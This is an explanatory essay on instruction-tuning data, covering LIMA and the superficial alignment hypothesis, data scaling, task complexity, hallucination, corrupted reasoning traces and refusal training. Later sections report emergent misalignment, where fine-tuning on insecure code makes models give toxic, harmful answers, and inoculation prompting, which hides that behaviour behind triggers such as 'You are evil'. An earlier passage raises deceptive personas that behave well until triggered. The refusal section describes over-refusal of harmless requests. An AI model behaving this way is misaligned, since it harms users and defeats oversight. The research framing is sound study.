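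A small set was enough by LIMA's measures, but other explanations also fit this result. Fine-tuning might add abilities whenever the demonstrations teach them, and LIMA's demonstrations of advice, explanation and storytelling may have taught few. The study also did not test the LLaMA model before fine-tuning, so it can't show which abilities the model already had. URIAL is better evidence on that point because it produced similar behaviour from a prompt alone.

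The LessWrong critic mainly objects that the researchers ran no capability benchmarks. *MetaAI* lists several that were available, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. The critic also objects to human preference as the only criterion for comparing LIMA with its rivals, because RLHF is meant to make a model safe and consistent, not to win such comparisons. A chatbot that gives slightly better responses than its rival nine times in ten but abuses the user the tenth time would still win. The LIMA paper partly concedes this, noting that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often lead to a weak response.

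Some readers thought the critique went too far. One replied that human judgements are generally better than benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly designed. The same reader found it impressive to compete at all with GPT-4, then the best model available. Another pointed out that this kind of training is very unlikely to raise a model's score on an exam like MMLU. That is probably true, but it is also a reason to run the exam. If LIMA had scored the same as its base model on tests of knowledge while people greatly preferred its responses, the result would have directly supported the hypothesis.

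The critic also argues on theoretical grounds that fine-tuning on good demonstrations can't rule out harmful responses. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including deceptive ones who behave well until something triggers them, and such a writer could have produced the same demonstrations. A reader replied that ruling out harmful responses isn't part of the hypothesis, and the critic conceded that the LIMA paper never defines how much tuning would be sufficient. Much of the dispute depends on that standard, because a thousand demonstrations may be enough to make a model usually helpful but too few to ensure that it never gives a dangerous answer.

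### Where more data keeps helping

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) supplied some of the missing benchmarks. They fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations. They fine-tuned other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either the school mathematics problems in GSM8K or questions that require finding one fact and then using it to find another, such as what government position a film's leading actress held. GPT-4o then compared the responses, using the instructions the LIMA researchers had given their judges.

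| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge, GPT-4o, overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the model's chatbot style, which evidently affected the judge's verdicts more than correctness did. The judge did better on the two-step questions, so win rates are not always misleading, but they can't replace a count of correct answers.

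The gap in accuracy is partly because the task-trained model had practiced on the same kind of problem as the test. Only that model had learned the GSM8K format, in which a marker precedes the final answer, and this may have helped if the scoring program used the marker to find the answer. Even so, LIMA's demonstrations brought out less mathematical ability than the same number of worked problems did.

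The study's main experiment increased the amount of data. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and up to 10,000 examples, or until the dataset ran out. They then fitted a power law,

P = a·D^(1/b)

Here P is the score in per cent and D is the number of examples. A larger b means extra data helps less. The gains below are calculated from the published values of b for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

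| Task | b | Relative gain in score from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7.66 | 35% |
| Two-step questions | 7.77 | 34% |
| IFEval, after training on Conifer | 11.90 | 21% |
| IFEval, after training on Dolly | 21.12 | 12% |
| Coding | 23.43 | 10% |

For mathematics, a is 19.47, so the formula gives scores of about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. The score therefore improves substantially well past LIMA's 1,000 examples. But doubling a score takes about 200 times as much data, and coding improves much more slowly. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because the score would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples. Each task was tested with only a handful of dataset sizes, so the results show that scores keep rising over the tested range but don't establish that they follow this formula.

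The two rows for IFEval support LIMA's emphasis on the choice of data. Dolly contains ordinary requests, such as how to start running, while the Conifer examples contain many explicit constraints, as IFEval does. According to the fitted curves, about 200 Conifer examples improve IFEval performance as much as 15,000 from Dolly. The number of examples mattered in both cases, but far less than their similarity to the test.

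Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew. This is probably the best evidence for distinguishing learning format from learning to reason. It confirms the hypothesis for format but is evidence against the idea that models learn everything else quickly too.

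A rising score doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the ability to reason. The base model may already have been able to solve many of the problems, and the extra examples may have made it use that ability more reliably.

Another experiment tested new knowledge more directly, using 100 news events from after March 2023, when the training text for the Llama 3 model ended. For each event, the researchers wrote a direct question, such as who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a harder one, such as who that singer's father is. Fine-tuning on the direct questions and answers raised the base model's accuracy on the harder questions from 12% to 37%. For a model that had first practised two-step questions, accuracy rose from 27% to 55%. The harder questions were not in the training data, so at least some of the time the models could use the facts they had learned.

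Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge to a model, which contradicts the strictest version of the hypothesis. The LIMA paper makes the weaker claim that knowledge is learned "almost entirely" during pretraining, and a hundred news items are very little compared with what a model learns from trillions of tokens. Practice on two-step questions also raised accuracy on the direct questions from 8% to 32% before the model had seen any of the events. Since the practice data contained no new information, that part of the gain must have come from better use of what the model already knew, or from better guesses.

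### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis point to small datasets, small changes in parameters, and prompts that work without any training. Critics take the hypothesis to predict that performance will stop improving after a few examples, and find that it doesn't. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of this disagreement to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace these words with a measure of how much information someone must add to a base model for it to reach a given score.

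A task T consists of a distribution of inputs, such as school mathematics problems, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that achieves at least that score:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

If the program can also use a model's parameters θ without counting their length, the complexity becomes C(T, δ | θ). A program that solves word problems from scratch would need rules for English, planning and arithmetic, and would presumably be very long, but one that can call a base model may need only a good prompt. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that for many useful tasks C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small.

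No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs of three kinds and kept the best. The first kind contains a prompt with worked examples, sometimes with a description of the task, as in URIAL. The second contains compressed demonstrations, which the program unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model. The third contains trained parameters, such as the small set of weights that LoRA adds to a model.

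The researchers compressed text using the model's own predictions. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is its supervised fine-tuning loss in bits instead of nats. Demonstrations that already have high probability under the model therefore add very little to a program's length.

For the main tests, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the developers of Olmo 3 added instruction data. Without adaptation, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit program raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%. The program takes up 545 bytes, about the length of 90 words of plain text, and most of it is the script that runs the model. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6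 to 34.4 BLEU.

The 32-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a typical image file. The last six points therefore took about 275 times as much information as all the earlier gains. On IFEval, the models reached their best scores with programs of slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

This explains how both sides could be right. Supporters have mostly looked at the start of the curve, where a small amount of information improves performance a lot. Raghavendra and colleagues looked further along, where performance still improves but each additional point takes much more data. A base model can already contain nearly everything required for a good score and still need a lot of information to reach its best score.

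The 4,358 bits for mathematics were enough for a good score, whereas the 10 million bits for IFEval were needed for the best score, so the two figures don't show that following constraints is thousands of times more complex than arithmetic. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model needed about 5 million bits for its best score in mathematics and about 25 million for its best on IFEval, five times as many. That is still awkward for the original hypothesis, since following instructions was supposed to be the easy part. If each of LIMA's 750,000 tokens took two bits on average, which is an assumption for illustration, the whole dataset would contain about 1.5 million bits, less than the models needed for their best scores on IFEval.

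Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pretrained models with fully post-trained versions. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, so a short prompt could reach almost all of the available performance. Post-training also raised the best scores. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, they rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Olmo 3's post-training included reinforcement learning, so the effects of post-training can't be attributed to demonstrations alone.

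The post-training data for both families also included GSM8K and IFEval training material. A model that has already practised a task needs little further information to do it well, so the overlap could explain part of the drop in complexity. The researchers acknowledge this and added translation and an inference task to help separate the two effects. The overlap does not affect the 4,358-bit result, which used a model from before post-training.

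All the lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. The bounds can be very loose. SmolLM3 before post-training reached its best mathematics score with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all its parameters at 16 bits each, so the program evidently stored a complete new set of parameters. A program could in principle instead include the compressed training data, which takes up only about 30 million bits, and repeat the training. The true complexity is therefore probably at least a thousand times lower than the measured one.

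The other half of the definition, that the task is complex without the model, is harder to check because someone would have to prove that no short program solves the task without it. The researchers can only presume this for tasks such as word problems. They also set no cut-off for how few bits count as superficial, because any choice would be arbitrary, so the hypothesis becomes a curve to measure instead of a claim that is true or false.

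A short program isn't necessarily easy to find, either. The measured length doesn't include the work of searching for the program, and a developer may need many examples and a lot of computing to find the right 545 bytes. Task complexity is therefore a better guide to what the base model already contains than to how much data to collect.

### LIMA beside current datasets

Developers of open models generally use far more than 1,000 demonstrations. The instruction datasets for the OLMo 2 models contained 939,104 and 866,138 prompts, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and Olmo 3's supervised stage had about 2.1 million examples. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports 939,000 examples for Tülu 3 and more than 40 million for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron collection, which it describes as the largest open post-training corpus.

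| Dataset | Examples | Multiple of LIMA |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 1 |
| OLMo 2, smaller mix | 866,138 | 866 |
| Tülu 3 | 939,000 | 939 |
| Olmo 3, supervised stage | about 2.1 million | 2,100 |
| Llama-Nemotron, all post-training | over 40 million | over 40,000 |

The difference is even larger in tokens. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, including the data for reinforcement learning, and SmolLM3's at 37.5 billion. Those totals are about 60,000 and 50,000 times LIMA's 750,000 tokens. But Olmo 3's total is less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage of pretraining for its 7-billion-parameter model.

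Most of the extra data teaches skills that LIMA hardly touched. *TrajLong* (2026) draws on Nvidia datasets with 707,052 examples of calling software tools and 278,880 customer-service conversations that involve tool use. The collection Nvidia released with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) likewise covers agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps, as well as reasoning and general abilities. Ettinger and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning an efficient way to give smaller models strong reasoning. Small sets of reasoning solutions can also have a large effect, but they too must show the kind of work the developer wants.

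These large datasets may include examples that don't help, because machine-written solutions are easy to add. But a thousand demonstrations would have room for only a few examples of each tool, programming language and kind of problem that a current assistant has to handle.

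## Whether the solutions have to be correct

LIMA's quality filter relied on readers' votes, which can reward a clear answer as much as a true one, and nobody can read through two million machine-written solutions. How much the remaining errors matter depends on what "correct" means. GSM8K includes a problem about a class in which two-thirds of the students have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and six students have both. A solution can be correct in four senses:

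- The answer is true (18 students).
- The reasoning is valid (6 × 2 = 12 students have brown eyes, and 12 × 3/2 = 18).
- The form is the one requested, such as worked steps followed by a number.
- The content is something the model already knows, which matters most for facts.

A solution can have any of these properties without the others. For example, it may reach the correct answer of 18 through two mistakes that cancel out, or state a true fact that the model never learned in pretraining.

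### Style without accuracy

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses, and some claimed that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on GPT-2 and on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord.

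At first the results looked excellent. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as at least equal to ChatGPT's. The model also imitated ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, the fine-tuned model 81%, and a second response from ChatGPT 83%. Fine-tuning also raised the share of responses in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%.

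Accuracy did not follow. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the fine-tuned model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Gudibande and colleagues found that the broad dataset made LLaMA worse:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
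| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Some of the drop may be due to answer format, because the benchmark requires an exact match and a chatty model may put the right name inside a longer sentence. But format can't explain all of it, since the broad data didn't improve scores on MMLU either, where the model only has to pick an option.

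The third row shows that imitation can work for a narrow task. ChatGPT wrote the questions and answers for that dataset, about 6,000, starting from ten examples. Few of them can have contained the answers to the test questions, so the models probably learned to give short factual answers using information from their earlier training.

ChatGPT's responses were presumably true more often than LLaMA's, so false solutions probably did not cause the failure. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that imitating a better-informed model may itself do harm, because it trains the imitating model to guess.

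### Facts the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among those who had proposed this explanation. Suppose a demonstration pairs the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the solution "Hubbard County", which the writer may have looked up. If the base model has no information about Benedict, it gives the solution a low probability, so training on it produces a large update. Training can lower the loss by memorising this pair or by raising the probability of a specific place name whenever a question mentions an unfamiliar place. Every demonstration of an unknown fact pushes the model in the second direction, so the effect can build up even though all the solutions are true.

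Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They first checked which questions the model could already answer by asking it each one with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question in all. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these was right, which happened for 36% of the questions, including the one about Benedict.

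The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of about 6,000 questions with true answers. The datasets differed in how well the model already knew the facts. The researchers either stopped training when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, or continued for 50 epochs, by which time the model had learned every training example. The test questions were about facts that were not in these datasets.

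| How the base model did on the training questions | Test accuracy, early stop | Test accuracy, 50 epochs | Accuracy on best-known test facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the model's most probable answer to each question in the last column was right with all ten sets of examples. After the model had memorised thousands of true but unfamiliar facts, it got almost half of those questions wrong.

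The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. With early stopping, removing the unknown facts from a mixed dataset made almost no difference, since the model had learned few of them by then. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the relationship with a linear formula fitted to the results after each epoch:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K/N − 8.3 · U/N

Here N is the number of training examples, and K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4 points. The measured accuracy with such a dataset fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

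The effect also spread to seven types of fact that were absent from the training data, where the coefficient for unknown examples was still negative, at −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are can therefore make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis.

Interference may also contribute, because storing new facts changes parameters that hold old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later evidence for both explanations. In one study, fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in their training data. In another, models assigned higher probability to newly learned names, even in unrelated contexts.

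Solutions that withhold the true answer can prevent much of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues took the half-unknown dataset and replaced the answer to every unknown question, including the one about Benedict, with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over the whole test, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8% after 50 epochs.

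A model can gain new facts and lose old ones at the same time, so these results are consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a model can learn and use a hundred news items through fine-tuning. It is uncertain how far the losses extend to ordinary instruction tuning, because Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short factual questions, and 50 epochs is an unusually long run. But InstructGPT's 16 epochs and LIMA's 15 also went past the point where accuracy peaked in their experiment, so the risk is not confined to extreme settings. Because of this risk, Llama 3's developers aligned their fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

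### Long solutions with errors in them

A mathematical solution depends less on isolated facts, so its errors may have different effects. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a trace, before giving an answer, and a small set of traces can teach this habit. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with traces, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. They also lengthened the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. The model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. *LIMO* (2025) also used a small, carefully selected set of hard problems.

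Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested whether errors matter when a model learns from so few demonstrations. They took 4,618 traces that another reasoning model had written and that ended in the right answer, deliberately damaged them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the altered versions. To test the effect of wrong answers, they used an equal number of traces that had ended in a wrong answer. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

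| Traces used for fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final explanation | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

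Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than the content of its steps. Training on wrong answers lowered the overall score by 3.2 points. They call this loss small, but it is a third of the 9.6 points that correct traces added. The estimate is uncertain because most of the loss comes from one benchmark, AIME 2024, where the model trained on wrong answers solved 9 of 30 problems instead of 12. The harm from shuffling the steps is better established, because it also appears on a benchmark of 500 problems, where the score fell from 89.2% to 81.8%.

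The loss function offers a simple explanation for why a model seems to learn mathematics from traces with randomly replaced digits, which contain statements like "1 + 1 = 3". If 70% of digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the right digit remains in 30% of places and returns by chance in another 7%. A model that imitated this data perfectly would give the right digit a probability of 0.37 and each of the nine others 0.07, so it would still write the right digit every time if it always picked the most probable token. When all digits are random, every digit has a probability of 0.10, which would explain why the score collapses between 70% and 100%. This calculation ignores the damaged digits earlier in each trace, which make the right digit harder to work out.

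Random errors therefore partly cancel out. Shuffled steps don't, because the model then learns from every trace in the dataset that a step needn't follow from the one before. Over 92% of the responses from models trained on shuffled steps began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. "Structure" in this experiment is thus a kind of validity. It concerns how the steps fit together rather than whether each calculation is right.

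The form of a solution can also matter more than whether it is correct. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on short worked solutions from a public mathematics dataset. Its score on the 500-problem benchmark fell from 84.8% to 70.4%, below the 88.6% scored by a model trained on wrong answers. Training on short solutions made the model write less. On hard problems it averaged 687 tokens per response, compared with 15,902 for the model trained on long traces.

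### Who wrote the wrong answer

The model in those experiments had already been through instruction tuning and could solve most of the easier problems. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, used base models and compared three kinds of solution. People wrote one set, and a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote the other two, one with right final answers and one with wrong ones. These are the results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model:

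| Task | Human solutions | Model's solutions, wrong answer | Model's solutions, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Reaching a target number (Countdown) | none available | 16% | 36% |

On the first three tasks, training on wrong solutions from a model helped more than training on correct solutions from people. Chandra and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that the model's solutions are closer to what the smaller model would write itself, so the smaller model has less to learn about wording. They tested this by having Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions for MATH without changing their content. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised the smaller model's score from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter model's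 score from 30% to 37%.

The second reason is that a solution with a wrong answer can consist mostly of sound steps. The researchers read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with right answers and found four fundamentally flawed. In one, the model counted some choices of courses twice, missed others and arrived at the right total of 9 by luck.

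Human solutions differ from a model's wrong ones in both writer and correctness. The last two columns keep the writer the same, and correct solutions do better there on every task except GSM8K, where the difference is 2 points. Correctness matters most in Countdown, which asks for a calculation that reaches an exact target from a few given numbers. A wrong answer in Countdown means the search failed, so fewer of the steps are worth copying.

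Training on thoroughly bad reasoning also did harm. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write solutions to MATH problems using made-up formulas and false lemmas, then mixed them with its correct solutions. As the share of flawed solutions rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the score fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. The base model had scored 12%, so fine-tuning on only flawed solutions was worse than no fine-tuning. These are the best test scores reached during training, so they make each dataset look somewhat better than it would in practice.

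### Whether filtering for right answers helps

Developers often discard solutions with wrong final answers. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps in *OpenThoughts*, as part of more than a thousand experiments on reasoning data. They generated 63,200 answers per dataset with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the answers that remained. For mathematics questions, filtering by having a GPT model verify the answers led to a score of 61.4 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for keeping a random half and 65.6 for keeping all 63,200.

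No filter clearly beat using all the solutions for code or science either, so Guha and colleagues did not filter them. Their final dataset of 1.2 million examples still produced the best 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on open data at the time. The choice of questions and of the model that wrote the solutions mattered more than filtering. Solutions from QwQ-32B trained better models than solutions from DeepSeek-R1, although QwQ-32B scored lower on several of the benchmarks.

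The result doesn't mean that wrong answers are as good as right ones. DeepSeek-R1 was a strong model, so there may have been few errors to remove. A verifier also tends to reject answers to the hardest questions, which may be the most useful for training, and it can be wrong.

Checking only the final answer is a weak test of whether the reasoning is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes small models trained on school mathematics problems, using valid solutions whose steps a program can check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the models' right answers came with invalid reasoning traces. If a developer built a dataset from these responses by keeping those with right answers, nearly a third of its traces would be invalid. Even valid traces can differ in value, and *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) examines one possible reason,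 that some continue long after reaching their conclusion.

### When reinforcement learning follows

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) found that errors did much more harm than Li and colleagues had found, but that later training could undo it. They sorted the mistakes of a small OLMo 2 model into six types, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. A program then inserted mistakes of these types into GSM8K solutions and carried each one through to the end. In the problem about the class, multiplying instead of dividing turns 18 students into 72. They made 361 datasets by varying the type, place and frequency of the errors.

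After supervised fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter model solved 43.6% of test problems when all the training solutions were correct. When all were corrupted, it solved 13.8% on average and almost none in the worst case. Several differences could explain why its performance fell so much more than in the earlier experiments: the model was far smaller, it had no earlier instruction tuning, GSM8K solutions have only a few steps, and the inserted errors were consistent, so they could not cancel out as random digits do.

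The researchers then trained every model with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers to the original problems. Accuracy returned to about 60% in nearly all cases, and the model trained on the worst corrupted dataset ended only 1.8 points below the one trained on correct solutions. A model given reinforcement learning without any demonstrations first reached 35%.

The demonstrations here contributed mainly form. Misra and colleagues also trained a model on eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, it solved 69.3% of problems, more than the model that had started from thousands of correct solutions (60.7%). A model trained on eight examples with true sums solved 60.9%. False sums seem unlikely to teach more than true ones, so differences of several points between single runs may be due to chance. The gap between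 35% and any of these results is too large to be due to chance.

The errors in the solutions did not matter for reinforcement learning because the reward was based on the right answer to each training problem, so the training still depended on correctness. This would not work for a request such as writing a condolence letter, which has no answer to check. The experiment also covers only one small model and one set of problems.

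### Wrong solutions that change behaviour elsewhere

The experiments on reasoning measured accuracy in mathematics and code, so they would not have shown whether bad solutions change a model's general behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises a study by Betley and colleagues (2025), which found that bad solutions can have this effect. They took models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them on responses containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful responses to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

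Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code did not have this effect either when the prompts presented the code as educational. The solutions contained the same kind of flaw with or without that framing, and only the request determined whether they betrayed the user or were a reasonable answer.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, found that incorrect data in many narrow domains, not just code, can produce the effect. The researchers traced it to "features", patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature represents a toxic character, and strengthening or weakening it could make a model more or less misaligned. This feature sometimes showed signs of misalignment before tests of the model's responses did.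 The researchers also reversed the damage by fine-tuning on a small amount of good data, even when that data was unrelated to the original fault.

The toy model from earlier can be extended to show how a narrow fault could spread. Suppose that a model's response can come from a helpful writer or from an ill-meaning one, and that the ill-meaning writer has probability v. By the same derivation as before, one demonstration pushes the logit of v by

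push = r − v

where r is the probability that the writer is ill-meaning after seeing the solution. Let v be 0.01, and suppose an ill-meaning writer is 50 times as likely to slip a security flaw into ordinary code. Then r = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99), or 0.34, and the push is 0.33. If all subjects share this logit, training on code makes ill-meaning responses more probable everywhere. When a teacher asks for an example of insecure code, both writers would supply it, so r stays at 0.01 and there is no push.

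On this account, the effect of training on an error depends on what kind of writer would make it. Anyone could make an arithmetic slip, but confidently harmful advice is a sign of a careless or malicious writer. The account also fits the repair with good data, since training on good solutions pushes the shared logit back down.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training, which harmless data can also weaken. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, rather than just making a bad one more likely. It proposes testing this with a second training objective that preserves how the base model answers questionnaires in different roles. If the assistant still turned harmful, a shift between characters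 would be enough to explain the effect.

### Asking for the bad solution

If the request affects what a model learns from a bad solution, a developer can change the request instead of the solution. Inoculation prompting, which two research groups described in 2025, uses this idea. The developer trains the model with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction at test time.

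Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) applied this to insecure code in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. The resulting models very rarely showed emergent misalignment with an ordinary prompt. In the toy model, the added line has already raised v to, say, 0.95, so even a thoroughly malicious solution can raise it by at most 0.05.

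*Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, the subtitle of another 2025 paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, describes a method that the paper also tests on harmless traits. The researchers used responses that were both playful and brief, and wanted a model to learn only the playfulness. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it would have with neutral prompts, and hardly any briefer. Instructions that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to work better. Some instructions overshot, which can also happen in the toy model. If a prompt makes the model predict more brevity than the solution shows, r is below v and the push is negative.

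Inoculation hides a trait more than it removes it. Tan and colleagues could easily bring the misaligned behaviour back with the prompt "You are evil", and to some degree with "You write insecure code". Even "You write secure code" had some effect. A model that behaves well in ordinary tests may therefore still misbehave when a user's prompt resembles the one used in training.

This makes prompts more important than they seemed from Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, in which models trained with blank prompts still learned to answer requests. When the prompt is blank, nothing in the training example shows whether a bad solution was requested.

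### Which errors are worth finding

Occasional small mistakes in otherwise coherent solutions do the least damage, especially in a large model that already gets most such problems right. One example is the labeller's mistake of writing 860,000 instead of 866,000. Wrong final answers are also tolerable when most of the steps are sound, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers can make up for much worse solutions. Correct solutions are still preferable, because models usually learned more from them than from incorrect ones by the same writer.

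Consistent errors do more harm, as do steps that do not follow from one another and solutions too short for the task. Checking final answers would miss some of these faults. Solutions may also contain true facts that the model does not know. A fact-checker would approve these, so a developer has to find them by questioning the base model before training, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

Solutions that betray the person asking deserve the most attention, because training on them can affect a model's answers on subjects far from the training data. To identify them, a reviewer has to read each solution together with its prompt, since the same insecure program may belong in the dataset with one prompt but not another.

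## Teaching safe behaviour through example responses

For most prompts, a good solution does what the prompt asks. A request for a guide to breaking into a house needs a different kind of solution, and someone has to decide what it should be. It can be a refusal, usually with a reason. It can give partial help, such as telling a worried parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix without explaining how to make a poisonous gas. It can also offer a safe alternative, as URIAL's example answer did for the user who wanted to torture a friend who had stolen from them.

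### The wording and the boundary

A model has to learn from such demonstrations both how to word a refusal and which requests to refuse. The wording is easier to learn because refusals use a few stock phrases.

The boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer is harder to teach, because each demonstration marks only one point on one side of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset contains 100 harmful requests with the word "kill", all refused, and two harmless ones, both answered. A model that used only that word would minimise its loss by refusing 98% of the time, so it would usually refuse to explain how to kill weeds. Its average loss on the choice between refusing and answering would be only about 0.10 nats per prompt, so learning a better rule would reduce the loss very little. If the dataset had 98 more harmless requests with the word, all answered, the word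 would not help predict whether to refuse. The average loss would then be 0.69 nats, and the model could reduce it only by using the rest of the sentence.

Models therefore learn much of the boundary between answering and refusing from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Ordinary demonstrations also help. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 and other models on both harmful and benign prompts. They also mixed in general instruction data, because almost all the short task requests in their safety data were paired with refusals. They filtered the general data to remove every response that opened with a refusal.

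### Eighty answers with a point of view

Before InstructGPT, Solaiman and Dennison tested how far a very small dataset could change what GPT-3 wrote on sensitive subjects (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, 2021). They chose eight topics, including violence, health and terrorism, and wrote down a position on each. Their position on health, for example, was that the model should not diagnose conditions or present unconventional medicine as a scientific alternative to treatment.

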